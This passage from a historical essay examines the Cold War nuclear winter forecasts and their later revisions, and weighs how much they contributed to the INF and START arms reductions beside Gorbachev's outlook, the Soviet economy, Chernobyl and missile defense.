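Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had been doing similar calculations. Its internal report of August 15, 1983, *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange* (Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues), considered a war of 5,300 megatons. According to the report's overview, smoke could cut the visible light reaching the ground by 90 percent or more and cool continental land by up to 30°C. The laboratory's own two-dimensional model, in which smoke spread gradually north and south, gave a milder average cooling of 5 to 10°C over northern land, with larger drops far from the sea.

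The Livermore scientists also doubted several of the TTAPS inputs. They thought there might be half as much fuel, and that the fraction that became smoke might be as little as a tenth of the TTAPS figure. Together those changes would cut suburban smoke from 124 million tons to about 6 million. But Tarter and colleagues thought TTAPS might also have erred in the other direction, because more of the fuel might burn and the smoke might stay up longer. They settled on a total of 208 million tons and warned that this could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

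Michael MacCracken, one of the project's leaders, presented preliminary estimates at a conference in Sicily a few days later, but the report remained internal for decades. The National Security Archive (2024) described it as recently released. The report is good evidence that the concern extended beyond critics of nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence for the numbers, because Livermore used a similar war scenario and started from much of the same research.

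### The Soviet model

In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, at the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, simulated the effects of a nuclear war on climate with a three-dimensional model. The model divided the atmosphere into boxes, so it could represent winds, continents and oceans. Forty days after the simulated war, temperatures had dropped by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe. The cold region stretched from Chad to Novosibirsk, and the worst effects were in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Sagan called the simulation "still very crude" but counted it as an independent confirmation.

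The Soviet simulation was only partly independent. Aleksandrov had worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, and his group's model was a simplified version of an American one, with boxes more than 1,000 kilometers across. The smoke estimates also came from Western studies. In a 1985 report quoted by Scouras and colleagues, the Pentagon complained that the Soviets had so far chosen "to mirror back to us our own technical analysis." The Pentagon had political reasons to play down Soviet science, but this complaint was fair, because if the Americans had overestimated the smoke, the Soviet results would contain the same error. The simulation did show that severe cooling could still occur in a model with winds and geography, which the TTAPS model lacked.

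### Sagan's threshold

The TTAPS calculations suggested that small amounts of smoke would do little harm, but that the damage would increase steeply once about 100 million tons rose at the same time. From this, Sagan estimated a crude threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers then had about 18,000 strategic warheads, the kind meant for each other's homelands.

The threshold mattered because a first strike would probably cross it. By Sagan's count, the United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had several dozen bomber bases and other important targets. At two or three warheads per target, an attacker would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. Many of the silos stood in open farmland, but strikes on other targets could start large fires in nearby cities or forests. Winds would carry the smoke and dust back to the attacker's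 country, perhaps within ten days. Sagan called such an attack "tantamount to national suicide," even if the other side never fired back.

Ordinary deterrence depends on the victim's retaliation, but Sagan argued that the attacker would suffer even if the victim never retaliated. A leader who believed this would see little value in a lead, and in the payoff table that change made holding back attractive. Sagan's argument also gave the two governments a target for cuts, which was to bring both arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter.

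Sagan acknowledged loopholes. A government might plan an attack just small enough to stay under the threshold, though he thought this would leave the enemy with too many weapons. Or it might build small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before exploding and so start few fires. He called these "the perfect post-TTAPS first-strike weapon" because they would remove the danger to the attacker. Nuclear winter could therefore have encouraged a new arms race in cleaner weapons. A treaty against aiming at cities would not help much either, because a crew could change a missile's target within an hour of an inspection.

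The newer simulations that the National Academies compared cast doubt on the threshold. In them, cooling grows roughly in proportion to the soot when the amounts are small and then levels off, whereas Sagan expected it to start slowly and then accelerate. Because the simulations begin with soot already high in the atmosphere, they don't rule out a threshold in how fires lift it there, but they don't support the idea of a safe number of warheads.

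### How the forecasts became milder

The TTAPS model left out the oceans, which would warm the land, and it spread the smoke over the hemisphere instantly, whereas real smoke would drift in patches and partly rain out. Sagan acknowledged that winds from the sea might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left out this correction to provide what he called a margin of safety, which is reasonable in a warning but biases the estimate toward more cooling. Other omissions had the opposite effect. The model assumed normal rain throughout the lower atmosphere, although smoke heated by the sun would probably suppress rain and last longer.

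| Study | War (megatons) | Smoke (million tons) | Cooling of northern land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | 5,750 or 10,000 | 200–400 | Not calculated |
| TTAPS baseline, 1983 | 5,000 | about 225 | About 35°C, before any correction for oceans |
| Livermore, 1983 | 5,300 | 208 | 5–10°C on average, more inland |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 | 180 | 10–20°C |

The smoke estimates in the table are all close together, so the milder forecasts came mainly from better climate modeling. The agreement on smoke is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because they all relied on the same few measurements of fires. The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, gave a range of 20 to 650 million tons of smoke across its scenarios.

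In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published the best-known criticism, "Nuclear Winter Reappraised," in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included oceans, seasons and the removal of smoke by rain. In it, northern mid-latitude land cooled by an average of roughly 12°C after a war in July, and much less after a war in winter, when there is less sunlight for smoke to block. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better name and that human extinction was extremely unlikely.

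In a 1990 review, "Climate and Smoke," the TTAPS scientists lowered their cooling estimate substantially, from 35°C to about the Research Council's range. The change made less difference for farming, because by Sagan's figures a drop of 12 to 15°C in the growing season would still eliminate American wheat and corn.

### What scientists know now

Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began to study a possible nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In the standard scenario, each country explodes 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over the other's cities, and the fires put about 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. Most models that include a full ocean give a maximum global cooling of about 1.4°C, somewhat more than the eruption of Tambora caused. The models differ on how long the cooling would last. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented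 ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its original amount. A more recent model at Livermore put this at two to three years.

A larger disagreement is over whether 5 million tons of soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires themselves. They found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tons, less than a twentieth as much, would rise above 12 kilometers, too little to cause any cooling they could distinguish from normal variation. Yet when they put 5 million tons into the stratosphere of their climate model, the surface cooled by as much as 2°C, close to what other groups had found. Reisner's group based the fuel in its fire simulation on an American suburb, and a dense South Asian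 city might burn quite differently.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories doubt them. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their emphasis. He may be right, but we can't determine how much soot a burning city would produce from who employs the scientists, and scientists at Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, took the danger seriously in 1983.

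Congress ordered the National Academies review partly because of these contradictions. The committee did no modeling of its own. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and how a war would unfold. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, about a fifth of the explosions in the TTAPS baseline. The committee fitted a curve to existing simulations, which levels off at about 10°C of global cooling for very large amounts of soot. That average includes the oceans, so the drop on land would be larger.

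The National Academies list many uncertain inputs, and most of them concern the fires:

- how much fuel modern cities contain, and how much of it would burn once the blast had turned buildings to rubble
- whether separate fires would merge into firestorms
- how much of the smoke would be black carbon
- how high the smoke would rise, and how much would rain out on the way

The Australian wildfires of 2020 provided a partial test. They put about 1 million tons of smoke into the stratosphere, and satellites tracked isolated bubbles of it rising as high as 35 kilometers, so self-lofting does happen. But most of the smoke stayed below about 22 kilometers, which implied that only about 2.5 percent of the smoke was black carbon. The TTAPS group had assumed 30 percent, and many recent studies assume 100 percent. City smoke is probably blacker than forest smoke, but nobody knows by how much.

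The effect on food is also uncertain. *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of the evidence, calls for pilot field trials of crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

### A danger that nobody had experienced

Kennedy and Khrushchev learned about nuclear danger by living through the Cuban Missile Crisis, but nuclear winter was a forecast. Sagan admitted that nobody could verify it by experiment, "at least not more than once." To believe in it, a leader had to trust a computer model, and the modelers said that their smoke estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten. Skeptics could therefore resist the conclusions without disputing the physics. Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had long argued for American nuclear superiority, did this by insisting that there were too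 many unknowns. President Ronald Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible," according to the National Security Archive.

In one way, the nuclear winter forecast was a better reason for restraint than the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officials had concluded from the crisis that they needed more missiles. That conclusion was harder to draw from the forecast, because extra warheads would not protect anyone's harvest from the cold.

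## Did nuclear winter help bring about the arms reductions of the 1980s?

Research on nuclear winter probably contributed a little to the arms reductions of the 1980s, almost entirely through its influence on the Soviet side. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from March 1985, said years later that the research had spurred him to act. In private at the time, he talked more about the cost of the arms race and American missile defenses.

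### What the two countries agreed

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987. It eliminated 2,611 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, according to the American physicist von Hippel (2013) in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*. The most important Soviet missile was the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads, and threatened all of Western Europe. The United States gave up the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes of launch from West Germany.

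The INF Treaty's inspection rules went far beyond anything Moscow had accepted before. In 1963 Khrushchev ended up refusing even two or three foreign visits a year. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10 by the end of a 13-year inspection period. Inspectors also counted the missiles at the start and watched the other side destroy them. Some inspectors lived outside the gates of missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out.

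START I, which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on July 31, 1991, cut each side's deployed long-range warheads by roughly half. Inspectors could pick a deployed missile and count the warheads on it. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the outline in December 1987, and American hesitation partly explains the delay. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2008) show that Gorbachev was ready for rapid cuts in December 1988, when Bush, then president-elect, asked for time to review the issues. The Archive thinks this delayed the treaty by at least a year.

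Both treaties have since ended. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. START I expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, expired in February 2026. The two governments had suspended New START's inspections in March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and never resumed them. No treaty now limits how many long-range nuclear weapons either country deploys.

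A smaller measure survives from the 1988 Moscow summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give advance notice of long-range missile launches. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so.

### Reagan's offers came before the research

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes eliminating medium-range missiles |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces a missile defense program |
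| September 1983 | Soviet satellites give a false alarm of an American attack |
| October 1983 | Carl Sagan presents nuclear winter to the public |
| November 1983 | NATO holds the Able Archer exercise; ABC broadcasts *The Day After*; Soviet negotiators walk out of the missile talks |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power; arms talks resume |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
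| April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit fails |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

The main terms of both treaties came from American proposals that predated the research on nuclear winter. In 1981 Reagan offered to eliminate medium-range missiles. In 1982 he proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, and START I eventually set that limit at 4,900. He also disliked nuclear weapons before the research appeared. In March 1983, seven months before Sagan's first article on nuclear winter, he called for making these weapons "impotent and obsolete" in the speech that launched his missile defense program.

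So, as with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, we mainly need to explain why Moscow accepted something it had earlier refused. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first Pershings arrived in West Germany and weeks after Sagan's article. Any fear of nuclear winter among the Soviet leaders of that time was not enough to keep them negotiating.

Soviet leaders already understood that a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone before scientists warned of nuclear winter. In November 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared in Geneva that a nuclear war "could not be won and must never be fought." One of Reagan's advisers took this for a major reversal of Soviet policy. The historian Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had agreed on the point since the 1970s. The Politburo nevertheless continued to build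 missiles.

### Gorbachev's later testimony

The best-known evidence for nuclear winter's influence is an interview that Gorbachev gave in 2000, published in Salon as *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*. He said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us." He was answering a question about whether the environment now needed steps as daring as those he had taken on nuclear weapons. He was also running an environmental organization, so nuclear winter, as both a nuclear and an environmental danger, was a natural example.

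Gorbachev made a more modest claim in an earlier interview, which Zubok quotes. He told the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov in 1994 that he had felt no drama on taking control of the nuclear arsenal in 1985, because he already understood its power. "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter,'" he added. This is somewhat better evidence because it refers to a particular moment, but he did not say the research had changed his policy. He also said that a thousandth of the arsenal could destroy all living things on earth, which goes well beyond what the scientists had found. Even the smallest war in the original American study used several times that share, and it would have left much of life on earth intact.

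A third piece of evidence is probably worthless. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Gorbachev mentioned Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence on ending proliferation. The magazine points to no record of the meeting. American officials took detailed notes at the Moscow summit that spring, and neither Sagan nor nuclear winter comes up in three of them:

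- the private talk of May 29, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The President's First One-on-One Meeting With General Secretary Gorbachev* (1988)
- the full meeting of May 30, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*
- the private talk of May 31, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *President's Second One-on-One Meeting with General Secretary Gorbachev* (1988)

Gorbachev had an obvious opportunity to mention Sagan on May 30, when he complained that Reagan listened only to scientists like Edward Teller, who championed missile defense, and ignored those with very different views. He didn't name any of the scientists he said Reagan ignored. These notes don't cover every conversation at the summit, and the two leaders met again in New York that December, so he may have mentioned Sagan on another occasion.

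Testimony like Gorbachev's can show that a leader had heard of an idea, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the idea mattered among many other reasons. Gorbachev was looking back after nine years in one case and fifteen in the other, when he had lost power and his country no longer existed. He may also have preferred to credit fear for all life on earth, since it is a more flattering reason for making concessions than a failing economy.

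The closest thing to evidence from the time is a remark Gorbachev made to former president Richard Nixon, who visited Moscow soon after Chernobyl. Gorbachev argued that a country would gain nothing by arming itself while its rival did nothing. The weaker side could explode its bombs on its own soil, which would mean "suicide for it and a slow killing for the adversary." Sagan had similarly argued that an attacker would die of the consequences even if nobody fired back. But Gorbachev may have been thinking of radioactive fallout, which would also kill slowly and which he had just seen spread across his own country.

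### Scientists with access to Gorbachev

The research could easily have reached Gorbachev through Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Velikhov started the Soviet work on nuclear winter, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that other American intelligence agencies helped prepare. He told a contact that he had personally briefed Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov and Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. None of them still held those posts when Gorbachev made his main decisions, but Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers.

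Velikhov also led a committee of Soviet scientists who opposed the arms race. After Reagan's missile defense speech in 1983, they wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired, to ask whether American physicists had changed their minds about such defenses. The Americans replied that they had not, and flew to Moscow that November. Committee member Sergei Kapitsa, a physicist with a weekly television program, had just explained nuclear winter to American viewers.

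In von Hippel's account, however, the advice that changed Soviet policy was about other subjects, much of it about nuclear testing. On July 30, 1985, Gorbachev announced a moratorium on Soviet tests, which he kept extending until February 1987. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt. In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording from Norway of a half-kiloton chemical explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometers away. The instruments had detected it during an earthquake.

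Two months earlier, Velikhov and von Hippel had brought several Western groups to a workshop in Moscow. The workshop led one of them, an American environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Several members of the Politburo objected to letting Americans in. When Gorbachev asked whether to go ahead, Velikhov told him, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" The Soviet Union had admitted foreign monitors to its test site after decades of treating them as spies.

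The scientists also helped persuade Gorbachev not to copy Reagan's missile defenses. They calculated that decoys and other countermeasures would work better and cost much less. In September 1985 Gorbachev publicly called missile defense "sheer fantasy," and over the next two years he phased out most of the Soviet programs.

Von Hippel was describing his own friends and work, but his account is specific and others could check much of it. It shows that scientists had real influence on Soviet arms policy, but it contains no case in which they used nuclear winter to argue for a particular cut. When von Hippel discussed nuclear winter's effect on Gorbachev in a Retro Report documentary, he relied on Gorbachev's own statements.

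### Propaganda abroad and silence at home

In December 1984 the CIA and its partners expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research." They believed Moscow was using the subject as propaganda to convince Western scientists, and through them Western voters, that the United States had too many weapons. Soviet officials publicly called nuclear winter certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties. The agencies had seen no significant interest from the Soviet military. They suggested that larger emergency food stocks would be one sign of real concern, since people would have to survive about a year without a harvest.

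The propaganda charge is plausible and is a good reason not to treat Soviet speeches of 1983 and 1984 as evidence of fear. But the agencies admitted that the leaders' private views "are not known," and their forecast was about a leadership that lasted only three more months. A later leader can come to believe an idea that the government first spread for its own advantage.

At home, the Soviet government tried to keep nuclear winter quiet. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that historians have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement, and that it resonated on both sides of the Cold War. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, summarizes Rubinson's argument about the Soviet Union. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group in Moscow, held demonstrations to publicize the danger, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated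 hooliganism." The government's refusal to inform the public strengthened the belief that it did not care about its people. Nuclear winter became a symbol of free speech, and Rubinson concludes that it had a much deeper effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

This is good evidence that nuclear winter encouraged dissent, but weaker evidence that it led to arms cuts, because Brodsky was in prison and had no say over missiles. Rubinson counts nuclear winter among many causes of the end of the Cold War. Knoblauch suggests only that it may have given Gorbachev more reasons to scale back his military commitments.

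### How Washington used the idea

Reagan took nuclear winter seriously, at least in conversation. In February 1985 he said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no winner because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it."

The following month his secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, sent Congress a report that it had ordered on what the research meant for policy. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that severe cooling was possible but stressed that nobody could predict how severe. He then argued that the danger made the administration's existing programs more urgent:

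- **Deterrence:** The United States could not count on fear of the climate to stop a Soviet attack, so it still needed strong nuclear forces.
- **New weapons:** More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads and would start fewer fires. A freeze on new weapons would stop this improvement.
- **Missile defense:** Even a simple defense might limit the damage to the climate more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept soon.

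Sagan told a House hearing that the Pentagon had used the study to justify its policies rather than to reconsider them. He said he would have given it a D, or perhaps a C minus, if a graduate student had handed it in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. The complaint was fair, since every program Weinberger defended was older than the research. But Weinberger's argument about accurate weapons was not absurd, because Sagan himself had worried that nuclear winter would encourage governments to build cleaner weapons.

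The historian Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible but did little to shape policy. According to Knoblauch, Badash also held that the Reagan administration took over the idea to promote deterrence and missile defense. For the United States, Badash's conclusion that nuclear winter did little to shape policy is hard to dispute.

### The scares of autumn 1983

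The idea of nuclear winter reached the public during the most dangerous period since the Cuban missile crisis, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other scares. On September 26, 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm.

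In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practiced the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet commanders feared that it might be cover for a real attack and put aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war, partly because much of the evidence is secret. In 2015 the American government released a 1990 review that concluded the Soviet fear had been genuine. In 2021 the State Department published a memorandum with more details of the Soviet alert by Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe at the time, but the CIA has defended in court its refusal to release its own copy.

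Petrov's false alarm can't have influenced Reagan, because it remained secret until the 1990s, but the Able Archer exercise may have. On November 18 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. The entry does not mention the exercise, but a private diary from the time is the kind of evidence that is missing for nuclear winter. In January 1984 Reagan gave a noticeably friendlier speech about Soviet-American relations. The change was mostly in tone, however. The missile talks remained suspended for more than a year, and Gorbachev was not yet in charge of Soviet nuclear policy.

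*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, also affected Reagan. He saw it in October 1983, before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed." In the same entry he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. The Pershings arrived in West Germany the following month. The film seems to have strengthened his hatred of nuclear war without changing his policy.

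About 100 million Americans watched the film on November 20. In a televised discussion immediately afterwards, Sagan compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000. Many viewers therefore saw the film and learned about nuclear winter on the same evening.

Both fed a protest movement that already existed. Wittner argues in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that critics of the arms race pushed an administration with little interest in arms control into negotiating. Public pressure probably made Reagan readier to talk, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union accepted terms it had rejected in 1981.

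### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive fallout over a huge area. Zubok thinks the accident "forced [Gorbachev's] hand" and pushed him from conventional nuclear thinking toward his instinct for abolition. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze later said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes." The government had to mobilize troops and resettle whole towns, which reminded many officials of the Second World War. For decades Soviet leaders had taken that war to mean that the country must never again be militarily unprepared. But there was no enemy at Chernobyl, and secrecy had made the disaster worse.

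Gorbachev was already pursuing disarmament before Chernobyl. He had declared the test moratorium nine months earlier, and in January 1986 he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The accident affected the pace and terms of disarmament. According to Zubok, Gorbachev decided immediately afterwards to seek a breakthrough in arms control. That year, at talks in Stockholm on military forces in Europe, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in an arms agreement for the first time. This prepared the way for the inspection rules of the INF Treaty.

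Shevardnadze's remark is also late testimony, but in this case Soviet behavior changed soon after the Chernobyl accident. The accident gave leaders direct experience of something they had known only from reports. Reagan cited it in Moscow in 1988, telling Gorbachev that Chernobyl had released a minuscule amount of radioactivity compared with the smallest nuclear warheads.

### Money, missile defense and the Pershings

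Gorbachev's remarks to his colleagues before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 are the best direct evidence of his motives. If the Soviet Union tried to match Reagan's programs, he said, it would be "pulled into an arms race that is beyond our capabilities," and it would lose. *Geneva to Moscow* likewise says the cost of the arms race was bankrupting vital sectors of the Soviet economy. Gorbachev wanted to spend more on civilian industry and living standards, and he couldn't do that while pursuing military parity.

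The Soviet economy alone doesn't explain why the reductions came when they did. It had been stagnating since the 1970s, and earlier leaders had responded by protecting the military budget. The INF Treaty also saved little money, since the Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles it destroyed under the treaty. The economic motive is a much better explanation of why Gorbachev wanted to end the rivalry than of any particular cut.

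Zubok finds no evidence that Reagan's missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), caused panic in the Soviet Union, though some Americans credit it with frightening the Soviets into concessions. Soviet scientists estimated that countermeasures would cost about a tenth as much as the American system. In March 1986 Gorbachev said to the Politburo, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!"

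The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) gave Moscow a reason to return to the talks, but for the next two years it mostly prevented agreement. At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States give up testing missile defenses in space, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate missile defense from nuclear cuts. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that SDI would fail on its own. Gorbachev soon dropped the link, and ten months later he signed the INF Treaty.

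American missiles in Europe gave Gorbachev a more specific reason to sign the INF Treaty. Soviet leaders considered the Pershing II the most threatening weapon they faced because it would leave them so little time to respond, and a treaty could remove it. In the summer of 1986, a group of Soviet military experts proposed giving up the Soviet SS-20 missiles to get rid of it. One observer later called this the start of practical work on reductions.

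### Gorbachev's own outlook

The Soviet position changed soon after Gorbachev took power, and he differed from his predecessors in important ways. He had made his career in agriculture and had little interest in the technical details of nuclear strategy. When it was his turn to order retaliation during a simulated American attack, he said he would not press the button "even for training purposes."

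He also stopped insisting on strict equality. Before Reykjavik, he dropped the old demand to count British and French weapons on the American side, and he did so without consulting his generals. He offered to halve the number of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, the most valued part of its arsenal. In May 1986 he told Soviet diplomats in a closed speech that neither a world war nor the arms race could be won. This change of belief makes restraint possible in the payoff table.

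Gorbachev's outlook was only one reason for the change. His colleagues already wanted to resume arms talks, and even the conservatives among them supported cuts. Two senior officials from the old arms control establishment, Georgy Kornienko and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, wrote the plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. But it is hard to imagine Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, accepting unequal cuts and foreign inspectors. Gorbachev's outlook also included his views on the economy and nuclear danger, so research on nuclear winter may have helped shape it. If so, the research deserves part of the credit that historians give to his character.

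### How much each cause contributed

| Cause | Contribution | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev's outlook | Very large | Soviet policy changed within months of his taking power, and he accepted unequal cuts |
| Soviet economy | Large | He gave it as a reason in private at the time, though it doesn't explain the date |
| Pershing missiles | Large for INF, small for START | The treaty removed the weapon that Soviet leaders feared most |
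| Chernobyl | Moderate | It came after the first proposals, but sped up the talks and weakened resistance to inspection |
| Missile defense | Mixed | It helped restart the talks, then blocked agreement until 1987 |
| War scare of 1983 | Small | It may have softened Reagan's tone, but no limits followed for four years |
| *The Day After* | Small | It moved Reagan without changing his policy |
| Nuclear winter | Small in Moscow, close to none in Washington | Gorbachev knew the research, but only his later testimony connects it with the cuts |

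The grade for nuclear winter is the least certain. Many Soviet records are still closed, including the recommendations of a commission on missile defense that Velikhov led. There would be good reason to raise the grade if a memorandum from 1985 or 1986 showed Velikhov or Gorbachev using nuclear winter to argue for a particular cut. Without the research on nuclear winter, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably still have signed the INF Treaty at about the same time and on about the same terms.

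## Under what conditions has shared danger led rivals to accept limits?

Frightened rivals have accepted limits mainly when a limit that required little sacrifice and was easy to check was already available. Without one, their leaders have usually gone back to competing, and some narrow escapes have hardly frightened anyone. Researchers disagree about whether a near-catastrophe makes people more careful. Even when it does, two governments that would both gain from a limit may fail to agree because the necessary inspections would reveal too much.

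### What leaders learn from danger

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning, in which people find better means to the same goal, from complex learning, in which they rethink their priorities. Soviet officials who decided after the Cuban missile crisis that they needed more missiles showed simple learning. Gorbachev's conclusion that nobody could win the arms race was complex learning, the kind that makes racing less attractive.

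Nye also divided the nuclear relationship into five areas: the weapons' destructive power, control over their use, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He found more learning in some areas than in others. Leaders can therefore learn a lot from a crisis about one problem and nothing about another. Kennedy and Khrushchev learned about control from the crisis of October 1962, and the hotline was meant to improve it, but neither government concluded that it had enough weapons. Nye also noted that changes in political power determine whose learning matters, and both men were out of office within two years.

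In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue that threats and military build-ups helped cause the Cuban missile crisis, because each side took the other's attempts at deterrence as signs of aggression. In their account, the crisis ended because Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared war and came to understand each other's interests. If this is right, fear helps most when each leader can see that the other is also afraid. A leader who seems to be the only one afraid may attract more demands, as Kennedy did over Berlin in 1961. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a similar worry among today's arms control advocates that looking too eager would encourage the other side to ask for concessions in unrelated disputes.

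Michael Cohen argues in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2015) that leaders become much less willing to take risks once they have believed that nuclear war was hours or days away and that they had some control over whether it happened. He relies partly on laboratory studies in which people who had seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, took fewer risks in later choices. Fear had little effect on people who thought they had no control over its source.

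Cohen applies this to three leaders of new nuclear powers. Each challenged a rival, was frightened, and then stopped:

| Leader | Nuclear capability | Fear of imminent war | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev | Missiles that could reach the United States, 1959 | October 1962 | Stopped pressing over Berlin and made concessions in the test ban talks |
| Mao Zedong | First test, 1964 | 1969, after border fighting with the Soviet Union | Agreed to measures to prevent clashes, and used no more force on that border |
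| Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan | About 1990, before he took power | May 2002 | Allowed secret talks with India, while deaths in Kashmir fell |

There is good evidence that the leaders were afraid. Khrushchev said that December, "It would have been insane not to have been scared." Mao had tunnels dug across the country, and China's leaders left Beijing. Cohen's theory also suggests why the Berlin crisis of 1961 ended a testing moratorium while the Cuban crisis revived the test ban talks. In his view, Khrushchev did not fear imminent war over Berlin. This explanation is a little too convenient, because a leader's fear is hard to measure independently of what the leader does next.

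A larger difficulty is that Cohen explains why leaders stop provoking their rivals, not why they limit weapons. Khrushchev gave up on Berlin while the Soviet build-up continued. Mao's scare did not lead to any agreed limit on Chinese or Soviet weapons. And Gorbachev accepted the deepest cuts of the Cold War without having faced a crisis like 1962. Cohen thinks knowing how a nuclear war might start is not enough to change policy, which fits the small effect of the nuclear winter research. But Gorbachev's example shows that leaders can accept limits without having come close to nuclear war themselves.

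Leaders can also learn the opposite lesson. Cohen's later book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, examines how nuclear weapons first embolden the states that acquire them. According to NIICE's review, he argues that proliferation is dangerous when leaders learn that nuclear assertion is safe. A leader who takes a risk and suffers no consequences may take a bigger one.

### Why a narrow escape can be reassuring

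Psychologists have found this effect in ordinary life. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They argue that organizations fail to learn from these events because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. The managers may still be able to state the statistical risk correctly, but it no longer worries them.

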